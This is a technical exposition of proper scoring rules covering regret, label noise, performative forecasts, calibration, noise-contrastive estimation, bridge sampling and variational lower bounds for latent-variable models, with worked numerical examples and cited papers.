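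The theorem also identifies the global maximum but does not guarantee that training will find it. For a single input and any increasing link, the expected score of a proper rule never falls as the raw output moves toward the correct value. Reid and Williamson point out that a sum of such functions need not have this property, so the average over inputs can have local optima.

Two equally frequent inputs are enough for an example. Suppose the first has η = 0.2 and logit s, and the second has η = 0.9 and logit s − 10. Under the quadratic rule, one local optimum is near s = −1.4, where the first prediction is correct and the second is close to 0. The average regret there is about 0.405. The global optimum is near s = 12.2, where the second prediction is correct and the first is close to 1, with an average regret of about 0.32. Between them, at s = 5, the average regret is about 0.71. A procedure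 that starts at s = 0 and changes s in small steps that each reduce the average regret will therefore stop at the worse optimum.

This model is also misspecified, and the misspecification matters. If the raw output is linear in the parameters and some setting of the parameters gives η exactly, the population average has no false local optimum under any strictly proper rule. Moving in a straight line toward that setting brings the raw output closer to its correct value at every input, so the expected score does not fall at any input along the way. This argument doesn't cover neural networks, because they are not linear in their parameters.

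The premise that expected scores are finite always holds for the quadratic, logarithmic, spherical and boosting rules, because their generators are bounded on the interval from 0 to 1. It can fail for the other two rules. The linear-ratio generator is ½ μ²/(1−μ), and with equally frequent classes the average of G(η(x)) is a quarter of the average squared density ratio among class-0 inputs. This average is infinite if class 0 follows the standard normal distribution and class 1 follows a normal distribution with the same mean and twice the variance.

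The true posterior η now scores plus infinity, but so does a predictor that equals η wherever η is above 1/2 and outputs 1/2 everywhere else. The maximizer is therefore no longer unique, even though η is strictly between 0 and 1 at every input. The log-ratio rule has a finite optimum for the same two distributions because it involves only the average logarithm of the ratio.

### Labels that differ from the ones that matter

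Training recovers the posterior of the labels it receives. Suppose that a careless annotator flips each label with probability α, independently of everything else. Among examples with input x, the fraction labelled 1 is then

η_α = (1−α) η + α (1−η),

and this is what a strictly proper rule leads the model to predict. With α = 0.1, a true probability of 0.7 becomes 0.66 and one of 0.95 becomes 0.86. Reid and Williamson conclude that strictly proper losses are not robust to any amount of such noise. Only η = 1/2 is unaffected.

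Flipping labels in this way moves every probability toward 1/2 but never past it, so a user with a threshold of 1/2 still makes the same decisions. A clinic with a threshold of 0.3, however, will wrongly treat patients whose true risk is between 0.25 and 0.3, because a risk of 0.25 becomes 0.3 when α = 0.1. If α is known, the true probability can be recovered as η = (η_α − α)/(1−2α).

When the class frequencies in the training data differ from those where the model is used, the predictions need a similar correction, with the factor ν from earlier.

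### Predictions that change the outcome

The theorem treats η(x) as a fixed number, but if people act on a forecast, the probability of the event may depend on the forecast itself. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe this dependence with a function f, where f(μ) is the probability of the event when the forecast is μ. They call a forecast honest if f(μ) = μ, meaning that it is still correct after people have reacted to it.

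Suppose that f(μ) = 0.525 + 0.25μ. The only honest forecast is 0.7, and its expected quadratic score is −0.21. If the forecaster announces 0.8, the event happens with probability 0.725 and the expected score rises to −0.205. The forecaster gains by exaggerating because this makes the event more predictable, and G is higher near 0 and 1.

The size of the error follows from the derivative of the expected score, which is now f'(μ) G'(μ) + (f(μ)−μ) w(μ). At an optimum strictly between 0 and 1 this is zero, so

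μ − f(μ) = f'(μ) G'(μ) / w(μ).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.25 × 0.6 / 2 = 0.075, the difference between 0.8 and 0.725. The best forecast is honest only if the forecast has no influence at that point or G is flat there. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, when f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost surely not honest unless it lies on the boundary. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes under the quadratic rule, and the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.100.

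There can also be several honest forecasts. In one of their examples, a newspaper's forecast of a bank run influences whether customers withdraw their money, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-confirming. Under the quadratic rule, the 10% and 90% forecasts score −0.09 and the 60% forecast scores −0.24, so even a forecaster restricted to honest answers has a reason to steer events toward an extreme.

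For yes-or-no events, a different rule can make the error as small as one likes. If G'(μ) = e^(Kμ), then G'/w = 1/K, so a large K keeps the forecast close to honest. But a large K also makes the rule's weight very uneven. Keeping the error below 0.01 when f has slope 0.25 requires K = 25, which makes the weight at a probability of 2/3 about 65 times the weight at 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule with such a guarantee has this kind of imbalance, and that no proper rule can give the guarantee for three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a class of rules that discourages it in a model that includes audits.

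When a forecast influences the outcome, there may be no honest forecast for a proper scoring rule to reward. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of a government that imposes social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 1/2. If distancing always prevents an outbreak and its absence always leads to one, every forecast is wrong. Boeken et al. propose forecasting the outcome separately for each policy, so that the forecast doesn't affect the probability it is meant to match. Ordinary proper rules generally still fail, because the forecasts influence which policy the government chooses and therefore which forecast gets a score.

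Standard classifier training mostly avoids the problem because it fits labels that already exist. If a practitioner deploys the classifier, collects new labels and retrains, each round replaces the prediction μ with f(μ). In the example above, a starting prediction of 0.8 becomes 0.725, then about 0.706, and converges to the honest prediction of 0.7. Oesterheld and colleagues find that several such procedures lead to honest forecasts, because these procedures hold the outcome probabilities fixed while choosing the prediction.

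### Strict propriety and calibration

A predictor is calibrated if, for every probability v that it assigns, a fraction v of the inputs given that probability have label 1. Calibration is easy to confuse with strict propriety, which is a property of the scoring rule rather than the predictor, because the true posterior maximises every strictly proper score and is also calibrated.

In the example with η = 0.1 and 0.6, the constant prediction 0.35 is calibrated, since 35% of all labels are 1. The quadratic fit, which predicts 0.26 and 0.52, is not. Yet the constant has an average quadratic regret of 0.0625 and the fit only 0.016. To see where these numbers come from, let κ(v) be the actual frequency of label 1 among inputs that receive prediction v. The average regret then splits into two parts:

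E[D(η, μ)] = E[D(η, κ(μ))] + E[D(κ(μ), μ)].

The first part of the regret comes from giving the same prediction to inputs with different probabilities, and the second comes from miscalibration. The constant has only the first kind of regret, and the fit has only the second. Changing the fit's predictions from 0.26 to 0.1 and from 0.52 to 0.6 would make it perfect, but no other constant would have lower regret.

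Calibration gives users some protection that a good score doesn't. Suppose a predictor assigns 0.4 and 0.6 to the same two inputs. Its quadratic regret is 0.045, which is better than the constant's. But a user with a threshold of 0.37 does worse with it than with the constant. The predictor causes a wrong decision at the first input, with a loss of 0.37 − 0.1 = 0.27, while the constant causes one at the second, with a loss of 0.6 − 0.37 = 0.23.

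Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, study this problem for sequences of forecasts whose users are unknown. They prove that well-calibrated forecasts guarantee that every user does about as well as they would by relying on the overall frequency, but that doing well under one scoring rule cannot guarantee this. Calibration is not necessary for this protection and is harder to achieve. Over T forecasts, the total calibration error grows at least as fast as T^0.528 in the worst case, while their algorithm keeps every user's total loss relative to the overall frequency to order √T.

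Maximising a strictly proper score over a restricted model class does not in general produce a calibrated predictor, as *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows. Its counterexample is logistic regression, which makes the logit a linear function of x and maximises the logarithmic score. The two classes are equally frequent, with class 0 uniform on the interval from −3 to 1 and class 1 uniform on the interval from −1 to 3. Where the intervals overlap, η is 1/2, but the best logit is approximately 1.45x, so the predictions there run from about 0.19 to 0.81. The model class contains a calibrated predictor, the constant 1/2, but it has a lower score.

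For any strictly proper rule, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no post-processing improves its population score. Post-processing means applying one fixed function to all of a predictor's outputs, as in the relabelling above. This result follows from the split of the regret, since the best post-processing is κ, which removes the second part entirely. The condition is weaker than global optimality because a predictor can meet it while being far from η, as the constant 0.35 does.

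For approximate calibration, Błasiok and colleagues allow only gentle corrections, in which the amount added to v changes no faster than v itself. The post-processing gap is the largest improvement in the quadratic score that such a correction can achieve. They compare it with the smooth calibration error, the maximum of E[(y−μ) h(μ)] over functions h that stay between −1 and 1 and have slopes of at most 1 in absolute value. Their theorem is

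(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error).

For the quadratic fit with predictions 0.26 and 0.52, the smooth calibration error is 0.0504. The correction that makes these predictions perfectly calibrated is gradual enough to be allowed, so the gap is the full 0.016, between the bounds of 0.0025 and 0.1008. For the logarithmic rule, the same bounds fail for corrections to probabilities, but a version with different constants holds for corrections to logits.

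For training, it therefore matters whether the model class contains the corrected versions of its own predictors. Suppose that it does, that training minimises the squared error plus λ times a measure of complexity, and that a gentle correction raises the complexity by at most 1. Any such correction that reduced the squared error by more than λ would lower this objective, so at the optimum the gap is at most λ and the smooth calibration error is at most √λ. Logistic regression usually lacks the corrected versions, because correcting a linear logit usually makes it nonlinear. Neural networks come closer, since a few more layers can carry out a correction. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this is why many modern networks are well calibrated, but their argument about how such networks train is heuristic.

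These results concern the population. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, prove a finite-sample version, in which the bound grows with the regularisation strength, the remaining optimisation error and the complexity of the model class. They also check the closure assumption for kernel methods, which build predictors from similarities between inputs. The assumption holds for the Laplace kernel with one input variable, but fails for that kernel with several variables and for the Gaussian kernel, where they still prove a bound that shrinks more slowly as the data grow.

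Two further papers refine the link between calibration and post-processing. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) considers restricted classes of corrections, such as increasing functions. It shows that, for suitable classes, these corrections can reduce proper losses only slightly if and only if a calibration error restricted to match the class is small. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) bounds the improvement from post-processing when the smooth calibration error is small and the predictions include some added random noise, and proves the bound tight up to a constant factor.

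Language models provide a test on a larger scale, because their initial training maximises the logarithmic score of the next token (a word or part of a word). Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They argue that if a model can predict this share before it starts to answer, it could use that prediction to improve its score whenever its confidence was miscalibrated, so training should remove such errors.

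In tests on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, those with only the initial training were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration broke down after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, which optimises a reward instead of the logarithmic score. It also broke down when models reasoned step by step before answering. The training objective hadn't changed in that case, but a model often cannot predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning.

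## Learning a density by telling data from noise

A classifier's odds estimate the ratio of two densities. If the density of class 0 is known, multiplying it by the estimated ratio gives an estimate of the density of class 1. Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE; Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) fits density models this way. It trains a classifier to tell the data from artificial noise whose density the user has chosen.

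The method is meant for models that specify a density only up to a constant factor. Such a model supplies a positive function φ(x) with adjustable parameters θ. The density is φ(x)/Z, where the normalising constant Z is the integral of φ over all x. Martino uses the example φ(x) = exp(−x⁴ + θx² − 16). Its integral has no elementary formula, but a computer can find it numerically because x is a single number. For images of 100 black-or-white pixels, however, Z is a sum over 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible images.

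Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a density, maximises the average of log φ(x) − log Z over the data. This requires the correct Z for every θ considered. Z cannot be fitted as a free parameter, because the average grows without limit as Z shrinks toward zero.

### The procedure

Let p1 be the unknown density of the data, p0 the density of the noise and m(x) = φ(x)/Z the density according to the model. The steps are:

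1. Choose a noise density p0 that is easy to evaluate and to sample from, such as a normal distribution.
2. Draw as many noise samples as there are data points. Label the data 1 and the noise 0.
3. At each point, compute the model's ratio r(x) = m(x)/p0(x) and convert it to a predicted probability of "data", μ(x) = r/(1+r) = m/(m+p0).
4. Adjust θ and Z together to maximise the score of these predictions.

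With the logarithmic rule, the objective is

J = E_data[ log( r/(1+r) ) ] + E_noise[ −log(1+r) ],

where the two averages are over the data and the noise. If m(x) = 0.2 and p0(x) = 0.1 at some point, then r = 2 and μ = 2/3. A data point there scores log(2/3) ≈ −0.405 and a noise sample scores log(1/3) ≈ −1.099.

This is logistic regression with the logit log φ(x) − log Z − log p0(x). The classifier's only parameters are those of the density model, so training the classifier fits the density.

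### Why the optimum is the data density

By the population theorem, the best prediction is the true posterior, here p1/(p1+p0). The model predicts m/(m+p0), which equals this posterior only if m = p1. If some setting of θ and Z makes m equal to p1, it therefore maximises the population objective.

The optimal m integrates to 1 because it equals p1, although the procedure does not require this. Doubling m everywhere would turn a correct ratio of 2 into 4 and a correct probability of 2/3 into 4/5, which lowers the expected score. The classification task therefore determines the scale of m as well as its shape, so Z can be fitted as one more parameter.

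Gutmann illustrates this in *NCE and its Generalizations* with φ(x) = exp(−θx²/2) and a free scaling parameter c that stands in for −log Z. The model is a proper density only if c = ½ log(θ/2π). Training can pass through pairs (θ, c) that violate this equation, but if the data have θ = 1, the population optimum is at θ = 1 and c ≈ −0.919, which satisfies it.

The noise must cover the data, meaning that p0 is positive wherever p1 is. Suppose the noise never exceeds 1 but some data do. Any x above 1 is then certainly data, and the prediction there is 1 whether m(x) is 0.01 or 100, so the score contains no information about the density there. Noise where there are no data is harmless in principle, because the true ratio there is zero and the model can learn it.

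### From the logarithmic rule to any strictly proper rule

The argument for the optimum uses only strict propriety. Zach accordingly replaces the logarithmic scores with those of an arbitrary strictly proper rule, which gives

J = E_data[ f1(r) ] + E_noise[ f0(r) ],

with f1(r) = S1(r/(1+r)) and f0(r) = S0(r/(1+r)). These two functions are the ratio form of the rule.

Propriety ties them together. Since μ = r/(1+r), the derivative of μ with respect to r is 1/(1+r)², and the chain rule gives

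f1'(r) = S1'(μ)/(1+r)² and f0'(r) = S0'(μ)/(1+r)².

The first-order condition for a proper rule, μ S1'(μ) + (1−μ) S0'(μ) = 0, says that S0'(μ)/S1'(μ) = −μ/(1−μ) = −r. The factors 1/(1+r)² cancel in the ratio of the two derivatives, leaving the compatibility condition

f0'(r) = −r f1'(r).

For f1(r) = log r, for example, the condition gives f0'(r) = −1 and hence f0(r) = −r, the log-ratio rule.

The derivative of f1 is the ratio weight, v(r). Substituting S1'(μ) = (1−μ) w(μ) and 1/(1+r) = 1−μ gives

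v(r) = f1'(r) = (1−μ)³ w(μ).

To see what v does, write r* for the true ratio p1/p0. A single x contributes p1 f1(r) + p0 f0(r) to the objective, and by the compatibility condition the slope of this contribution is

p0 (r*−r) v(r).

If v is positive, the contribution rises until r reaches r* and falls afterwards. Any increasing f1 with a matching f0 therefore gives an objective with the right optimum. The condition allows symmetric rules such as the logarithmic rule, although Zach concludes from it that they are excluded.

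Pihlaja, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *A Family of Computationally Efficient and Simple Estimators for Unnormalized Statistical Models*, derived the same family without using classifiers, although they noted that the logarithmic case amounts to logistic regression. They started from maximum likelihood and replaced the requirement that m integrate to 1 with a penalty, so that the objective became

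E_data[log m] − ∫ m(x) dx.

Changing m at a single x changes this at the rate p1/m − 1, which is zero only if m = p1. The integral equals the noise average of m/p0, so we can estimate it from noise samples. The result is the log-ratio objective, apart from a term that does not depend on the model. Pihlaja and colleagues then replaced the logarithm and the penalty with two general functions and derived the compatibility condition by requiring p1 to be the only stationary point. They also proved that the fitted parameters converge to the true ones as the samples grow, if the model contains p1, the noise covers the data and some regularity conditions hold. Their examples include the logarithmic, log-ratio and linear-ratio rules, and versions of the last two with data and noise swapped.

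| Rule | f1(r), for data | f0(r), for noise | v(r) | v(0.1)/v(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | log(r/(1+r)) | −log(1+r) | 1/(r(1+r)) | 1,000 |
| Quadratic | −1/(1+r)² | −r²/(1+r)² | 2/(1+r)³ | 1,000 |
| Spherical | r/√(1+r²) | 1/√(1+r²) | (1+r²)^(−3/2) | 1,000 |
| Boosting | −1/√r | −√r | ½ r^(−3/2) | 1,000 |
| Log-ratio | log r | −r | 1/r | 100 |
| Linear-ratio | r | −½ r² | 1 | 1 |

The first four rules have the same value in the last column because they are symmetric. If w(μ) = w(1−μ), then v(1/r) = r³ v(r), so v(1/10) = 1,000 v(10).

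### Models that cannot match the data

If no setting of the parameters gives p1, the fitted m may not integrate to 1, and its integral then depends on the rule. Suppose x takes the value A or B, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 in the data and 0.8 and 0.2 in the noise. The model gives both values the same density, 1/Z, so the correct constant is Z = 2. Under the logarithmic rule, the best Z is about 1.67, and the two fitted probabilities add up to 1.20. Under the linear-ratio rule, the best Z is about 2.86, and they add up to 0.70.

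The log-ratio rule gives exactly 2, and Martino shows why. For any fixed θ, the rule's population objective is largest when Z equals the integral of φ. Substituting that value leaves the average log-likelihood minus a constant. With exact averages, the log-ratio rule is therefore equivalent to maximum likelihood, whether or not the model can match the data.

### The regret as a distance between ratios

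For probabilities, the regret of a proper rule is the Bregman divergence of its generator G. The same holds for ratios, with the generator

H(r) = r f1(r) + f0(r) = (1+r) G(r/(1+r)).

Differentiating and using the compatibility condition gives H' = f1 and H'' = v. The shortfall from the best possible objective is then

J(r*) − J(r) = E_noise[ H(r*) − H(r) − (r*−r) H'(r) ].

The linear-ratio rule has H(r) = ½r², so the shortfall is the average of ½(r*−r)². The logarithmic rule has H(r) = r log r − (1+r) log(1+r). Under this rule, if the true ratio is 2 and the model estimates 1, the divergence is 0.170. One in three examples at such a point is noise, so the regret per example is 0.170/3 ≈ 0.057. This equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence for predicting 1/2 when the true probability is 2/3.

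Gutmann and Hirayama (2012), in *Bregman divergence as general framework to estimate unnormalized statistical models*, started from this divergence and showed that it leads to the same estimators as Pihlaja and colleagues found. They also extended the classification interpretation from the logarithmic rule to the whole family, and noted that the estimators work for discrete data too. Zellinger credits Sugiyama and colleagues (2012) with observing that many density-ratio methods minimise such divergences, and Menon and Ong with the general result for strictly proper losses. Menon and Ong's formula has an extra factor of ½ because they average over all examples, half of which are noise.

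The generator for boosting is −2√r. Zellinger instead gives r^(−3/2), which is the weight, up to a constant factor. In Martino's conversion between the generator and the two score functions, the two functions are swapped by mistake.

For small errors the divergence is approximately ½ v(r)(r*−r)², so v determines how heavily a rule weights errors of a given size at each ratio. Zellinger objects that the usual losses favor accuracy at small ratios, although large ones matter more in many applications. The last column of the table supports this for absolute errors, but the order reverses for percentage errors. A 10% error is 1 at r = 10 and 0.01 at r = 0.1, so its square is 10,000 times as large at r = 10. A symmetric rule's v is one-thousandth as large there, so the rule penalises the 10% error ten times as much, averaged over the noise.

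If r is close to 1 everywhere, v matters only through v(1), which is a constant factor. Gutmann and Hirayama use this to recover score matching, which fits the slope of the log density and so does not need Z. They make the noise by slightly perturbing a share of the data points, and compute the model's ratio by perturbing m in the same way, so that Z cancels. As the perturbations shrink, every rule in the family leads to score matching. They also show that for binary data, with noise made by flipping a chosen bit half the time, the linear-ratio rule gives ratio matching, another established method.

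### Noise that is too easy to recognise

Noise that covers the data can still be a poor choice. When the noise and data distributions are far apart, a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still estimate their density ratio badly. *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood*, by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, describes this "density-chasm" problem.

Suppose log r* is 20 at a typical data point and the model has log r = 10. The model's density there is too low by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. But the predicted probability of "data" is 0.99995 instead of 0.999999998, and the expected logarithmic score is only 0.000045 below its maximum, a difference that can easily go undetected in a finite sample.

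Yu and colleagues propose giving the noise more weight. With a factor M, the objective becomes

E_data[ log( r/(M+r) ) ] + M E_noise[ log( M/(M+r) ) ].

The objective's population value is that of ordinary NCE with M noise samples per data point, but it requires no additional noise samples. The ratio weight is M/(r(M+r)), which is the logarithmic weight when M = 1. As M grows, the weight approaches 1/r, the weight of the log-ratio rule, and Yu and colleagues prove that the gradient approaches that of maximum likelihood.

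With finite samples, M can be too large. The error from using a finite M falls as 1/M², but the sampling variance can grow as M²/n, where n is the number of samples. Yu and colleagues predict that the best M grows no faster than √n. In their experiments, intermediate values of M performed best.

### The normalising constant and bridge sampling

Statisticians and physicists estimated normalising constants from two sets of samples long before NCE. With θ fixed, the logarithmic version of NCE is the best-known of their methods.

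Write q(x) = φ(x)/p0(x), so that r = q/Z. Setting the derivative of the logarithmic objective with respect to Z to zero gives

average over data of 1/(1+r) = average over noise of r/(1+r).

At the optimum, the data's average predicted probability of being noise equals the noise's average predicted probability of being data. In terms of q, this becomes

Z = [ average over noise of q/(q+Z) ] / [ average over data of 1/(q+Z) ].

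Z appears on both sides, so one starts with a guess and repeatedly replaces it with the value of the right-hand side. For example, let φ(A) = 3 and φ(B) = 1, so the true constant is 4, and let the noise choose A or B with equal probability. Then q is 6 at A and 2 at B. Suppose the data and noise samples each consist of three As and one B. Starting from Z = 1, the next values are 4.25, 4.59 and 4.60, and they converge to about 4.61. The estimate is too high because the noise sample happened to contain too many As.

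Bridge sampling reaches the same formula from an identity. For any positive function b(x),

E_noise[ b φ ] = Z E_data[ b p0 ],

since both sides equal the integral of b φ p0. Each choice of b therefore gives an estimator of Z. With equally many samples from both densities, the choice that minimises the large-sample error is b = 1/(φ/Z + p0), and substituting it produces the formula above. The same choice underlies Bennett's acceptance ratio, which physicists use to compute differences in free energy. Martino concludes that, for a fixed θ, logarithmic NCE and optimal bridge sampling are the same method.

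Martino also works out the quadratic case and speculates that proper scoring rules correspond to bridge functions in general. The ratio weight confirms this. For any rule in the family, setting the derivative with respect to Z to zero gives

E_data[ r v(r) ] = E_noise[ r² v(r) ],

which is the bridge identity with b = r v(r)/p0. Under the log-ratio rule, Z is simply the noise average of q, which is 5 in the example. The linear-ratio rule divides the noise average of q² by the data average of q and gives 5.6, and the boosting rule gives 4.54.

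### Martino's comparison of the rules

Martino tested several objectives on data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, using normal noise of varying width. The model had to estimate the standard deviation, and each comparison averaged the squared error over 5,000 simulated data sets. When Z was also estimated, the logarithmic rule appeared to do best as the number of data points grew. With little data, other rules sometimes did better, and the boosting rule was comparable to the logarithmic one. Every method did much worse when the noise was much narrower than the data.

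A second test used the quartic model exp(−x⁴ + θx² − 16) with θ = 2 and a numerically computed Z. The logarithmic rule again came closest to maximum likelihood, and the boosting and log-ratio rules gave very similar results. Both tests used one-dimensional data and had one unknown parameter besides Z, so they provide little evidence about the high-dimensional models for which NCE is most useful.

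The comparison also includes an improper loss, 1/μ for data and 1/(1−μ) for noise. Minimising it makes the predicted ratio the square root of the true one, so the fitted density is proportional to √(p1 p0), the geometric mean of the data and noise densities. If the data have variance 1 and the noise has variance 4, the fitted variance is 1.6 however large the sample. Martino proposes a correction, but it applies the inverse of the required transformation, so the loss is still improper. The correct transformation turns 1/μ into 1 + √((1−μ)/μ), which is the boosting loss plus a constant.

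## Latent variables and the lower bound that needs concavity

NCE works without the normalising constant Z, but it still needs the rest of the model's density at every data point and every noise sample. Many models cannot supply it because they describe x together with latent variables z, which nobody observes. In a model of medical records, for example, z might stand for the results of tests that a patient never took. Such a model specifies a joint density m(x,z), and the density of x alone is the sum

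m(x) = Σ_z m(x,z),

or an integral if z is continuous.

The sum can have an enormous number of terms. A Boltzmann machine is a network of binary units, some observed and some hidden, and with 100 hidden units the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms for each x. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes a restricted version in which hidden units have no connections to one another, so they are independent given x. The sum then factors into a product of 100 sums with two terms each. In most models with latent variables, the sum can't be simplified this way.

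Rhodes and Gutmann (2019), in *Variational Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, call models with both problems "doubly-intractable", since computing the density requires both Z and the sum over z. NCE avoids computing Z but not the sum, because both terms of its objective, E_data[f1(r)] and E_noise[f0(r)], contain the ratio r(x) = m(x)/p0(x), and computing m(x) requires the sum. NCE still applies if the sum is short, as in a mixture model where z only identifies which of a few components produced x.

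Sampling a few values of z gives an unbiased estimate of r, but the objective contains f1(r) and f0(r), and applying a curved function to an unbiased estimate generally gives a biased one. If f1 and f0 are both concave, Jensen's inequality implies that the estimates of f1(r) and f0(r) are, on average, no higher than the true values, which gives a useful lower bound on the objective.

### Moving the sum outside the function

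Choose any distribution q(z|x) that is positive wherever m(x,z) is. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by q(z|x) gives

r(x) = Σ_z m(x,z) / p0(x)

= Σ_z q(z|x) · m(x,z) / ( p0(x) q(z|x) )

= E_q[ ρ(x,z) ], with ρ(x,z) = m(x,z) / ( p0(x) q(z|x) ).

The ratio is now the average of the weighted ratios ρ, with z drawn from q. If f is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

f(r(x)) ≥ E_q[ f(ρ(x,z)) ].

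Computing the left-hand side requires the whole sum. A single draw of z from q gives an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side, f(ρ), which depends only on m(x,z), p0(x) and q(z|x). *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes the logarithmic case as giving up exactness for a bound that is much easier to work with.

With f = log and without the noise density, the inequality becomes log m(x) ≥ E_q[ log m(x,z) − log q(z|x) ]. This is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), where "evidence" is a statistical term for m(x). Variational inference maximises this bound in place of the log-likelihood. *Tightening Bounds for Variational Inference by Revisiting Perturbation Theory* (Bamler, Zhang et al., 2019) states the bound for any concave f.

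If both f1 and f0 are concave, the argument applies to each term of the NCE objective:

J ≥ E_data E_q1[ f1(ρ) ] + E_noise E_q0[ f0(ρ) ].

Zach allows a separate distribution for each term, q1 for data and q0 for noise, because the two applications of Jensen's inequality are independent. Training maximises the right-hand side over the model's parameters and over q1 and q0 together.

### When the bound is exact

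Jensen's inequality becomes an equality if ρ has the same value for every z. That happens when q(z|x) is proportional to m(x,z), so that

q(z|x) = m(x,z)/m(x),

which is the model's posterior over z, the probability of each latent value given x. Every ρ then equals m(x)/p0(x) = r(x). For a strictly concave f, no other q gives equality.

At the earlier point, m(x) = 0.2 and p0(x) = 0.1, so r = 2. Suppose z has two values, a and b, with m(x,a) = 0.025 and m(x,b) = 0.175. If q gives each value probability ½, the weighted ratios are 0.5 and 3.5, which average to 2 under q. The model's posterior gives a and b probabilities of 1/8 and 7/8. If q equals this posterior, both weighted ratios are 2.

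One can bound the gap without knowing r. A concave function lies on or below its tangents, so f(r) ≤ f(ρ) + (r−ρ) f'(ρ) for every ρ. Averaging over q gives an upper bound on f(r), and *Bounding Evidence and Estimating Log-Likelihood in VAE* (2022) shows how to estimate it by replacing the unknown r with a second, independent draw of ρ. For f = log and the uniform q, the lower and upper bounds are 0.280 and 1.566, and the true value is log 2 ≈ 0.693. A q with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 is closer to the posterior and narrows the range to 0.671–0.722. *f-Divergence Variational Inference* (Wan, Li and Hovakimyan, 2020) also derives upper and lower bounds on the density, for a broad family of divergences between q and the posterior.

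### Why both terms must be concave

For a convex function, Jensen's inequality is reversed, so the average over q is an upper bound. The next table compares the exact terms in the two-value example with their averages under the uniform q.

| Rule | Data term, exact | Data term, averaged | Noise term, exact | Noise term, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −0.405 | −0.675 | −1.099 | −0.955 |
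| Quadratic | −0.111 | −0.247 | −0.444 | −0.358 |
| Log-ratio | 0.693 | 0.280 | −2 | −2 |
| Linear-ratio | 2 | 2 | −2 | −3.125 |

For all four data terms, the average is no higher than the exact value, as a lower bound requires. The averages of the logarithmic and quadratic noise terms are too high, because −log(1+r) is convex and −r²/(1+r)² is convex between 0.5 and 3.5. The log-ratio noise term, −r, is linear, so its average equals its exact value.

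The sum of a lower bound on one term and an upper bound on another is, in general, neither a lower nor an upper bound on the total. Suppose one data point and one noise sample fall at this x. Their exact logarithmic scores add up to −1.504 and their averaged scores to −1.630, which is lower. With one data point and four noise samples, the exact total is −4.800 and the averaged total is −4.494, which is higher. We therefore cannot tell from the averaged total alone whether the true objective is above or below it.

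The problem gets worse if training also adjusts q to maximise the noise term. As q puts nearly all its probability on a, the averaged logarithmic noise term rises toward −log 1.25 ≈ −0.223, which is the score of a noise sample where the model's ratio is 0.25, although the ratio here is 2. The objective can therefore improve without the model assigning less density to noise.

One could minimise over q in the noise term instead, since the smallest upper bound equals the exact value. But training would then have to maximise over the model while minimising over q, which is usually harder than a single maximisation.

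The condition that q be positive wherever m(x,z) is positive also matters more for the noise term. If q gives probability 1 to a, the average of ρ is 0.25 instead of 2. This only loosens the lower bound for log r, which is increasing, but it breaks the bound for −r, which is decreasing. The result for −r is −0.25, which is above the exact value of −2, so the bound fails even though −r is concave.

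Bamler and colleagues point out that if f is the identity, the average is exact for every q and therefore cannot be used to choose q. The choice still affects the sampling error. A single draw from the uniform q gives −0.5 or −3.5, whereas a draw from the posterior always gives −2. According to *Perturbative Black Box Variational Inference* (2017), an earlier paper on the same bound, an f closer to the identity generally reduces the bias and increases the variance. In high dimensions the variance can become very large.

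### Variational noise-contrastive estimation

Rhodes and Gutmann keep the logarithmic rule and bound only the data term. They estimate the noise term by importance sampling. They draw several values of z from q, average the weighted ratios to estimate r, and apply −log(1+r). If the average over z were exact, the noise term would be exact for any q, and the whole objective would be a lower bound on the NCE objective.

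With finitely many draws, the noise term is too high on average, again because −log(1+r) is convex. In the two-value example with the uniform q, the average estimate is −0.955 with one draw and −1.072 with five, while the exact value is −1.099. More draws reduce the error but add computation. Zach describes the method as only a partial success because an intractable marginal density remains in the noise term.

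Rhodes and Gutmann also derive the gap in the data term. Let κ = r/(1+r), the predicted probability that x is data, and write KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With equally many data points and noise samples, the gap at x is

KL( q ‖ posterior ) − KL( q ‖ mixture ),

where the mixture is κ × posterior + (1−κ) × q. In the example, κ is 2/3 and the two divergences are 0.413 and 0.144. Their difference is 0.270, the gap between −0.405 and −0.675 in the table. The first divergence, 0.413, is the gap for the log-ratio rule. The second, 0.144, is exactly the amount by which the averaged logarithmic noise term is too high.

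As the number of noise samples per data point grows, the second divergence shrinks to zero and the method approaches ordinary variational inference. Rhodes and Gutmann show that if q can be any distribution, maximising jointly over q and the model's parameters gives the same maximum as NCE. Alternating between setting q to the exact posterior and maximising over the parameters never lowers the NCE objective, but this is not guaranteed if q only approximates the posterior.

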